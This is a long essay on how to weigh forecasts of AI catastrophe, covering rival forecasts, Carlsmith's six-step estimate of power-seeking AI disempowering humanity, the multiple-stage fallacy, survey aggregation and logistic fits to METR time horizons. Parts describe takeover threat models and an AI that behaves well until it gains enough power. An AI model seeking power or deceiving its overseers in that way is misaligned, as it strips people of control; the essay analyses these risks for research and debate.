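Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, attacks the argument at an earlier point. He asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has, as though scientists had drawn it in a lottery. To show that losing a rival can make a theory less probable, he imagines ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply some background claim. By the ordinary rule, ruling out the first hypothesis should raise each of the other nine from 10% to about 11%, but van Basshuysen gets just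 under 10% for the remaining four that imply the claim. He gets this by treating the fall in the claim's probability as further evidence, which is double counting because the fall is only a consequence of ruling out the first hypothesis.

His conclusion is still right in other cases, because the effect of losing a rival depends on how the rival disappeared. Suppose two groups forecast different outcomes from METR's time horizons, then learn that the time horizons are badly wrong. If one group withdraws its forecast, the other forecast has one fewer rival, but it has also lost its evidence and should become less probable.

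In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never grasped the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If unconceived alternatives are this common, a long search will often find none even when many exist. Raising the 5% in the table's second row to 50% lowers the final credence from 47% to 32%, hardly more than the listener started with.

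### Has anyone searched?

A forecaster who relies on the second row has to show that many able people have looked for other accounts of where AI is heading. The evidence suggests that few have. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the AI safety camp has much older roots than their own school of thought, which was still taking shape. People more sceptical of catastrophic risks had come together only in 2024, especially during the debate over an AI safety bill in California. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still saw a "sparsity of thinking" among people who take both AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects seriously. They were announcing a new research organisation, STABL, to do that kind of thinking, so they had some reason to emphasise the shortage. But it is hard to name a large research effort that they overlooked.

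It also matters which rivals the search would accept. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid examined a "no alternatives" argument for MOND, a modification of Newton's laws that some physicists prefer to dark matter as an explanation of how galaxies rotate. They concluded that the argument fails because it relies on requirements, such as a particular standard of falsifiability, that have no bearing on which theory is right. Forecasters can make the same mistake by accepting only rivals as detailed as their own scenario. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, so a vague rival may well be more probable.

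titotal's reason for not offering a model, that it would be shaky too, supports the idea that the problem is too hard at least as much as it supports *AI 2027*. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that taking failed searches seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes, not to suppress them. Forecasters who want to cite the absence of rivals should therefore welcome people who try to build some, as the authors of *AI 2027* did with their contest.

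Critics have now produced several alternatives to the forecast. The best known is by Narayanan and Kapoor. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) offer another in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they trace the idea of runaway superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s.

### What a rival adds

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect delays afterwards, as companies turn new methods into products and people and organisations change how they work. They compare AI to electricity. Electric motors had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned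 their factories around them.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. In internal tests, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in practice it relied on a diagnosis that had already been made. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures will keep organisations from adopting AI quickly wherever mistakes are costly. They also expect this caution to catch misaligned systems, since a system would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. This argument is weakest for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power. They discuss that possibility and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

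This account helps with the problem Barnard raised because it describes part of the catch-all in enough detail for us to work out what evidence to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like real professional work. If they are right, steep benchmark curves with modest effects are roughly what we should expect. Suppose their picture describes the 196 safe situations that nobody had thought through, and that the forecaster's evidence turns up in 60% of them, as often as when catastrophe is coming. The evidence then appears in about 118 of those situations, along with 24 cases from the other safe worlds and 12 that end in catastrophe, so the listener's credence in catastrophe drops to about 8%.

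A rival forecast also allows later evidence to count against the critic. For example, AI research might speed up sharply as AI takes it over. If this would happen in 80% of the 12 catastrophe cases, 10% of the 118 and half of the 24, seeing it would take the listener from 8% back to 29%. If the speed-up failed to come when it was due, they would drop to 2%. If the critic had said only that something else might happen, the listener would have had no way to work out what either result meant.

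Both camps have accepted tests of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the biggest disagreement is whether, within two to ten years, AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that makes the models capable enough to overturn every argument about what AI can't do. In November 2025 the two camps wrote a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year improvement.

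Narayanan and Kapoor also made narrower predictions. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests between human and AI forecasters can test the forecasting prediction within months. Kapoor and colleagues plan to have AI agents attempt open-ended research at regular intervals. In the first round, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers start accepting such papers, that will be evidence against the slower picture, gathered by people who had hoped to confirm it.

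Even so, *AI as Normal Technology* contradicts a forecast of catastrophe less than it may seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could agree with them about the median and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and say they don't know what will come after the world they describe.

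The tests are also lopsided. The forecasters predict large changes within a few years, so they could be clearly wrong by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. A rapid transformation would quickly refute them, but a slow start would not prove them right, because the loop the AI Futures Project described could still begin as late as 2035.

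## Which general reasons for doubt make a catastrophe less probable?

Narayanan and Kapoor described a different future. Most doubters say only that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, that the argument for catastrophe has too many steps, that worriers mostly listen to other worriers, or that clever arguments for strange conclusions are usually wrong. These remarks require no knowledge of AI, but they may still be good reasons for doubt. We can test each by asking how it would affect the listener who went from 2% to 29%, and whether it would have the same effect on someone who had just heard a reassuring argument.

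### Nobody can foresee the future

Cowen's March 2023 essay used the printing press as one of its main examples. He argued that nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea what they would lead to, and that the same was true at the start of the fossil fuel era. In his view, people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but nobody is good at predicting the long-term ones. He concluded that every specific future for AI, including human extinction, is a distant possibility.

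He also suggested why thoughtful people might become too gloomy. It is easier to destroy than to create, so a story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, while one in which society adapts depends on countless adjustments that nobody can describe in advance. The future looks worse to people the longer they reason about it from scratch.

This is a good undercutting reason. If long reflection makes people gloomy about safe technologies too, their gloom is weak evidence of danger. But that only moves the listener back towards 2%. Cowen calls the catastrophe remote because every specific scenario is remote, which isn't enough. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning, but someone who holds 290 has a 29% chance. Catastrophe could likewise happen in many improbable ways.

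Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. He described the fallacy as inferring that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he wrote, nobody would take comfort in not knowing what to expect.

Alexander wasn't sure what Cowen was arguing, so he considered several versions. Cowen might mean that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, which leads to a dispute over competing base rates. He might mean that people should assume that an unproven danger doesn't exist. Alexander compared this with doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, before anyone had studied the question. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred ways the future could go.

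The starship example shows why counting possible futures is a bad way to estimate risk. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor, or they might have died long ago. Someone who lists 99 harmless possibilities alongside "the aliens kill all humans" could put the risk at 1%. Thinking of another hundred harmless possibilities would halve that estimate without making the ship any less dangerous.

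This way of counting relies on the principle of indifference. According to the principle, someone who has no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them all the same probability. It works well for dice, because everyone agrees that a die has six faces and that they are alike. There is no such agreement about how to divide up the future, and the answer depends on the division:

| Possibilities on the list | Probability of catastrophe |
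|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 50% |
| AI stays weak, or becomes powerful under human control, or becomes powerful and escapes control with catastrophic results | 33% |
| One kind of catastrophe and 99 kinds of safe future | 1% |
| 99 kinds of catastrophe and one kind of safe future | 99% |

The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a listener knows only that AI becomes dangerous at some time horizon between 1 and 1,000 working days. If they treat every length in that range as equally likely, there is about a 1% chance that the danger starts below 10 days. If they treat the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 days as equally likely, the chance is one in three. Both methods look neutral, and the listener has no reason to prefer either.

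Alexander's own default has the same defect. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose that greeblic things come in two kinds, light and dark, and that nothing is both. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors is also totally uncertain whether they are light greeblic or dark greeblic, so Alexander's rule gives each possibility 50%. Together these make the probability that bloxors are greeblic 100%, which contradicts the original 50%.

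Alexander used the rule only to argue that someone who gives a low figure needs a reason beyond ignorance. That is correct, but someone who gives 50% needs a reason too. His own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, came from thinking about the subject and not from the rule.

In the replies that followed, Cowen and Alexander disagreed partly over whether Alexander had misunderstood the original essay, as Alexander noted in *Open Thread 270*. Cowen's position is easier to defend if he wasn't counting scenarios. On this reading, he thinks people learn what causes what mainly from experience, and nobody has experience of AI that is more capable than humans. Abstract argument about such AI then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the listener should return to their prior. This is a respectable view, but it counts against any confident forecast, so someone who had reasoned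 their way to a 0.01% chance of doom should move up, just as someone who was 90% sure of doom should move a long way down.

Doubt about forecasts for a radically new technology also applies to some of Cowen's own claims. He expected the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, thought AI could help with other existential risks, and ruled out international cooperation. A defender could answer that Cowen was mostly giving advice. He argued that slowing AI down would not preserve the long period of stability because it is ending anyway. Even if that advice is sound, it gives no reason to think a catastrophe is less probable. A philosopher complains in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* of a similar ambiguity among colleagues who confidently dismiss AI risk. It is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't.

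### Having a range instead of a number

Some philosophers would say that Cowen and Alexander both ask for too much precision. A person with little evidence may have an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. We can picture the range as a committee whose members each hold a different precise credence. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences run from 0.1% to 10%, the person thinks catastrophe is less likely than not, but has no view on whether it is more likely than 2%.

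When evidence arrives, every committee member applies Bayes' rule. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the member at 0.1% moves to 2% and the member at 10% moves to 69%. The range is now much wider in percentage points, and catastrophe may now be more likely than not. If members also disagree about the likelihood ratio, and some put it as low as 5, the range runs from 0.5% to 69%.

An imprecise credence avoids the trouble with partitions, because nobody has to choose one row of the table above. But someone who claims to know nothing at all, and so starts with every probability between 0 and 1, can't learn anything about the question. However strong the evidence, some of those starting probabilities are low enough to stay near 0 after updating and others are high enough to stay near 1, so the range never narrows.

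People who want to learn must therefore rule out some probabilities at the start, and they need reasons for doing so. This is awkward for anyone who says both "I have no number" and "it's pretty unlikely", since the second remark puts an upper limit on the range. An imprecise credence may be the most honest response to a forecast about 2060. It lets the listener avoid choosing between 2% and 29%, but it isn't a reason to prefer the lower figure.

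### Too many steps

In *Of Commerce*, David Hume warned people making plans not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that will upset their reasoning. Cowen made a similar complaint about nine-part arguments for AI doom.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

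| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
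| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six claims seems plausible, and four are more likely than not, but the probability that all six are true is about 5%. Someone who judged the whole story by how plausible it felt might well have given it several times that probability, and multiplying the six probabilities would give them a good reason to lower their estimate. But the number of steps isn't a reason to go below 5%, because Carlsmith has already taken it into account.

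When he tried low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, calls this style of reasoning "a doomed methodology". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

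But the stages weren't independent, because whatever helped Trump through the first four would probably help him through the rest. Suppose, for example, that each of six steps towards a catastrophe has a 60% chance when considered on its own. Multiplying these chances gives just under 5%. But suppose the 60% is an average over two equally likely kinds of world, a careless one where every step has a 90% chance and a careful one where every step has a 30% chance. All six steps then happen in 53% of the careless worlds and almost none of the careful ones, so the probability of catastrophe is about 27%. Anyone who had watched the first five steps happen would be nearly sure they lived in a careless world, and should give the sixth about a 90% chance.

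Carlsmith knew this and made each probability conditional on the earlier claims. Yudkowsky replies that people still don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprising event changes their minds much less than seeing it. If Carlsmith made that mistake, and his third, fourth and fifth probabilities should have been 60%, 80% and 60%, his overall estimate would have been 14%.

A product also leaves out other routes to the same result, so Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. He thought adding a percentage point or two would cover such cases, and said he would feel much less worried if any of his six claims turned out false. Someone who sees many independent routes to disaster would add far more.

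Yudkowsky also worries that a writer can make anything look improbable by listing enough steps, because people tend to choose middling probabilities for each one. At 60% each, three steps give 22%, six give 5% and twelve give 0.2%. Carlsmith tried to check for this by restating his argument in three steps, and again got about 5%. That is only mildly reassuring, since he had already settled on his views and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

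The programmer Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy, and Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the final number. He accepted that it is hard to imagine earlier steps having happened, and asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. That seems the right request, since one bad forecast about Trump doesn't show that people should stop breaking problems down. As Carlsmith notes, an argument with few steps can hide how many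 conditions its conclusion depends on.

Reassuring arguments also depend on several steps. For example, one might argue that companies will notice when a system is misaligned, delay releasing it, see their competitors do the same, and then find a repair that works. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is about 41%. Cowen complains that survival looks improbable once people try to explain how everything will fit together. This is Yudkowsky's complaint in reverse, since a pessimist can divide safety into many steps just as a sceptic can divide catastrophe. In both cases, we should ask which steps the outcome requires.

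A critic can do better by naming a weak step, because a defender of the forecast then knows which claim to support. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the idea that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea, and that neither the leading philosophical defences nor the mathematical theorems establish that version. His argument bears most directly on Carlsmith's third claim. A listener who halved that claim's probability to 20% would end at about 2.6% overall.

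### Can uncertainty about each step lower the total?

Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that people overestimate the danger because they ignore how unsure they are about each step. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. Bates asked 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk to give probabilities for six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody had already invented AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

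Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random and multiply the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give about 1.3%. Bates summarized the 5,000 results with a single figure of 1.6%.

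That figure depends on the kind of average. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which for 5,000 results means multiplying all the odds together and taking the 5,000th root. It gives a lot of weight to results near zero and is the wrong average for a bet. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bags you draw a ball from. One bag has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 50 in 100. If you draw 100 times from each bag, about 51 of the 200 balls will be red, so the chance of red is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who kept selling bets on red at that price would lose a lot of money.

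Bates's own results show the same problem. In about 5% of the simulations the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. Those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of all 5,000 is just under 10%. (It falls short of 18.7% because Bates had also used geometric means for the answers to each question, which pushes up averages that are above 50%.)

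When the six answers are drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, so uncertainty about each step doesn't lower the total risk. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the total is higher. The respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%.

The case for geometric means is stronger when somebody is combining the opinions of different forecasters, and Bates cared more about the spread of results than about the single figure. The spread is useful because, if we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a high-risk one, it is very valuable to find out which. Bates identified the step most worth investigating as the one where a misaligned AI goes on to disempower nearly everyone. Respondents as a whole gave that step a probability of 57%, and those who considered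 themselves experts gave it 76%.

### A one-sided search

People who find the argument for AI catastrophe convincing may spend twenty years improving it, answering objections and teaching it to newcomers, while those who find it silly seldom spend their careers rebutting it. A listener who compares the two sides will therefore find the case for danger better prepared than the case against it. A similar imbalance would exist even if the danger were imaginary, because it arises with any doctrine whose believers care about it more than its critics do.

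Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. The friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily" selected for being concerned about it, and so is he, since he chose to write a report on it. He says he tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult. He also has a general sense that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that the people discussing them never considered.

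A simple model illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose the listener starts at 2% and hears five good arguments for danger and one against, all independent, each of which doubles or halves the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 16, which brings the listener to about 25%. If an equally determined search for reassurance would have found three more such arguments against danger, the full set would multiply the odds by only 2, and the listener would end at about 4%.

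The reduction is large, but it depends on a guess about how many arguments nobody has made, and that number could be zero. Funders who worry about AI have also paid people to look for such arguments. The Future Fund did so, and Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith worked for, ran an essay contest on AI in 2023 with a first prize of $50,000. A few months of essay-writing can't match two decades of work, and the funders chose the judges, but these efforts still deserve some weight.

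The bias affects how many arguments reach the listener and how polished they are, but not whether they are valid. It also doesn't change METR's measurements of what AI models can do, although it may affect which measurements people talk about. A listener who has checked an argument carefully therefore has more reason to rely on it than one who has only noticed that the pessimists seem to win the debates.

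Selection also affects reassuring arguments when they come from people with a reason to look for them. Engineers who think a company's product might kill everyone are less likely to work there, so agreement among its engineers that the product is safe is weak evidence. But someone with no stake in AI who looks at the case for danger, finds it weak and goes back to other work isn't selected in this way, and is the kind of person whose opinion gets left out. Selection can therefore give the listener a reason to lower their credence in a catastrophe without weakening all reassurance equally.

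### Loose concepts

Many of the arguments also use concepts that predate today's AI systems. Early writers often imagined a machine that pursued one fixed goal with perfect rationality. Language models learn from text and may not have goals in that sense, so an argument that is sound for the imagined machine may apply only partly to them. Similarly, an argument that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous may be right but have little bearing on a system slightly better than the current ones.

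Such mismatches add up over a long argument. Suppose each of six steps has a 90% chance of still holding when we apply its concepts to real systems. If these chances are independent, there is a 53% chance that all six hold. The listener at 29% should then drop to about 16%, according to the earlier formula for arguments that may be unsound. Carlsmith acknowledges that his claims are not precise enough for a prediction market.

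Vague words weaken optimists' arguments too. "Aligned", "under control" and "normal technology" are no more exact than "power-seeking", and someone who expects companies to keep AI under control should say what would count as losing control. Both sides would do best to replace these words with things people can observe. Evidence about how current models behave when they could exceed their instructions does more to settle the matter than another definition of an agent.

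### Arguments one can't answer

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man. Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the history of the ancient world, seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he found them devastating, then found the replies to them equally convincing. He stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, for instance, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since some of these arguments had to be wrong and all had seemed practically proven, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

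He points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. If a false argument would sound just as convincing to you as a true one, being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true, and you should keep your prior. In the running example, a listener in that position should go from 29% back to 2%. No other general reason for doubt has a larger effect, and this one doesn't require a flaw in the argument.

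The strength of this reason for doubt depends on the listener. Suppose a newcomer would find 80% of true arguments about AI unanswerable, and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so an argument the newcomer can't answer should raise their probability that it is true from 2% to just under 3%. A specialist might also find 80% of true arguments unanswerable, but only 4% of false ones. That ratio is 20, so the same argument should raise the specialist's probability from 2% to 29%. Two people who both fail to answer the same argument can therefore reasonably reach very different probabilities.

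A listener who finds *AI 2027* completely convincing could test themselves as Alexander did, by next reading an opposing account, such as *AI as Normal Technology*. The two can't both be right about how fast things will change. If each seems unanswerable while they are reading it, then being convinced by an argument on this subject is weak evidence that it is right. This applies to reassuring arguments too, so they shouldn't let whichever essay they read last decide the matter.

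Alexander doesn't recommend this attitude for everything. He usually trusts his own reasoning, except about notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are useful, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. His 33% estimate for extinction from AI suggests that he doesn't treat arguments about AI risk the way he treats Velikovsky's.

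The attitude also works best where there are experts to defer to. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but experts have no such agreement about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander cites a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher would say 5–10%. A listener who gave up on the arguments and deferred to one of these groups would probably hold a credence well below 29%, though not close to zero. If their prior had been 0.1%, deferring would raise their credence.

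These reasons overlap a great deal, so taking something off for each of them (the unpredictability of the future, the number of steps, the one-sided search and the cleverness of the arguments) counts some of the same doubt more than once. A listener who distrusts long arguments about AI because clever people can make anything sound convincing has already allowed for much of what is wrong with a one-sided search. Halving 29% once for each of the four reasons would give 1.8%, which is lower than the listener's credence before the forecaster said anything.

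## Can anyone tell when a growing trend will stop?

A common objection to AI forecasts is that nothing grows exponentially forever, so the growth in METR's time horizons must level off too. This is true. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a technology reaches its physical limits or stops being worth the money. But it is hard to say when growth will level off, and at what height.

### The shape of a levelling-off

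The simplest model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid because it is S-shaped:

f(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The inflection point, t₀, is when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. At t₀ the exponential term equals 1, so the curve is at half its ceiling.

Long before t₀, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the curve is almost identical to an ordinary exponential:

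g(t) = K exp(r(t − t₀))

Dividing one by the other gives the size of the gap between them:

f(t) / g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − f(t)/K

The logistic curve therefore falls short of the exponential by a fraction f(t)/K, the share of the ceiling it has already reached. It is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%.

Now suppose that a measurement can easily be off by 30%. The slowdown won't stand out from the error until the curve is about 30% below the exponential, and by then the curve has reached about a third of its ceiling. From there it can only triple, which is a little over one and a half doublings. Taking many measurements helps, because random errors partly cancel out. But observers also have to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential will pass close to the later points and make the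 slowdown look smaller than it is.

Time horizons have larger errors than this. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A logistic curve does not drop to half the height of the exponential it first followed until its inflection point, so a single measurement with that much error could not reveal a slowdown before then.

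In principle, three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, because it has three unknowns. Suppose that the first two measurements, taken a year apart, are 10 and 20. The ceiling then depends on the third, a year later:

| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 36 | 100 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 39 | 400 |
| 39.9 | 4,000 |
| 40 | None |

A 10% difference in one measurement separates growth that stops at 100 from growth that never stops. If the third measurement is 41, the growth rate is rising and no logistic curve fits. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine it. Early data can give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate, but not of the ceiling.

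### Why fitted curves bend too soon

Real growth need not follow a logistic curve, which makes the ceiling even harder to find. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe S-shaped growth more generally as

growth per unit of time = k × H(y) × y

where y is the current level, k is the early growth rate, and H is a brake that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling. For a logistic curve H = 1 − y/K, so the brake is slightly on from the start. But H could also stay at exactly 1 until y is halfway to the ceiling and only then begin to fall. Growth up to that point would be purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements of it would contain no information about the ceiling.

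Early data can easily fail to show where a trend is heading. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks in which a small part of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. The case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Similarly, the first people to buy a new gadget are enthusiasts, so their purchases may be a poor guide to how many other people will ever want one.

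Forecasters who fit a sigmoid to early data anyway tend to predict a slowdown too soon. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly refitted a logistic curve as a simulated outbreak unfolded. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one, where growth would start to slow, stayed close to the date of each forecast. Estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the estimated ceiling is usually best read as a lower bound.

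Sandberg and colleagues give the example of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, and took almost half a century to pass that level. World production kept rising, while forecasters kept predicting that its peak was near. In July 2020, researchers fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. About a year later, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

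By one rule of thumb, such forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of its ceiling, which agrees with the calculation for 30% errors. But you need to know the ceiling to apply the rule, so it works only when you can get the ceiling some other way, such as from the size of the population that a disease can infect.

Outside knowledge of the growth rate can also help. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, though any single estimate was much less certain than the second average suggests.

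### Epidemics and the weather

Epidemics are the best practice for spotting a turning point, because the data arrive daily and everyone soon finds out what happened. Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown three days later. By 29 March, the curve of active cases was visibly bending. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted those data with a model in which people move in and out of confinement. The model matched the past well, but it gave the measures only a 26% chance of making the epidemic peak and a 74% chance of merely slowing it down.

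The bend could not show whether growth would stop, because the curve also bends when exponential growth only slows. A lockdown that is too weak, for example, moves the epidemic from fast exponential growth to slower but still exponential growth. Likewise, if AI time horizons started to double every eight months instead of every four, the graph would bend, but the horizons would still grow exponentially.

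Spain tightened its restrictions on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. Castro and colleagues think the tightening, which came after the data they had used, may have played an important part, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong. Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. When they gave their model perfect artificial data from an epidemic that was out of control, it still gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Even after Spain's peak, their estimates of when the outbreak would end spanned about three months.

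Other outbreaks show much the same. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto, found that researchers would have needed five to ten days after each of three turning points to detect it. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the projected size of the outbreak stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But the Zika researchers also knew from biology, rather than from the shape of the curve, that the turning point would probably come before May, when mosquitoes start to become scarce there each year.

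Castro and colleagues compare epidemics with the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked in a 1972 talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, tiny differences grow into large ones, so nobody can forecast the details far ahead. Forecasters can still predict some broader patterns, though critics sometimes conclude that they can't predict anything about such a system. For example, we know that July in Madrid will be hotter than January, even though we don't know whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. The average temperature depends mainly on factors such as the amount of sunlight, which small disturbances in the air don't affect.

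A simple calculation behaves the same way. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. A small error roughly doubles at each step, so two starting numbers that differ by one part in a million lead to completely different values after about 20 steps. Someone who has measured the starting number imperfectly can't forecast the thousandth value, but can still forecast that roughly 200 of the first thousand will be above 0.9, because that is true for almost any starting number.

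Climate forecasts rely on this difference between details and averages, and a forecast of AI progress might too. Nobody can say which company will release the best model in 2028 or what that model will be bad at. But the general level of AI ability could still be predictable if it depends mostly on things that change steadily, such as spending on computers.

The trend could also be unpredictable, because averages and totals are not always stable. Epidemics aren't chaotic, but small differences in their growth rates compound into large differences in the total number of people infected. If one outbreak grows by 10% a day and another by 12%, the second will be almost three times as large after two months. A critic who appeals to chaos should explain why the total would be unstable, and a forecaster should explain what keeps it steady. Climate scientists can point to the balance between the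 energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why time horizons have grown so regularly.

### The fit that put the turning point in the past

METR's researchers found their trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date. A straight line on that graph means a constant doubling time, and their line had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. METR also considered a logistic curve and rejected it. The data showed no sign of slowing, and tiny differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings, as in the table of three measurements.

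In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so theirs should level off at roughly twice the horizons of models released around that date. METR had put OpenAI's o3, released that April, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109, which suggests a ceiling of just over three hours.

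The researchers said their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They thought continued exponential growth and a plateau were both plausible.

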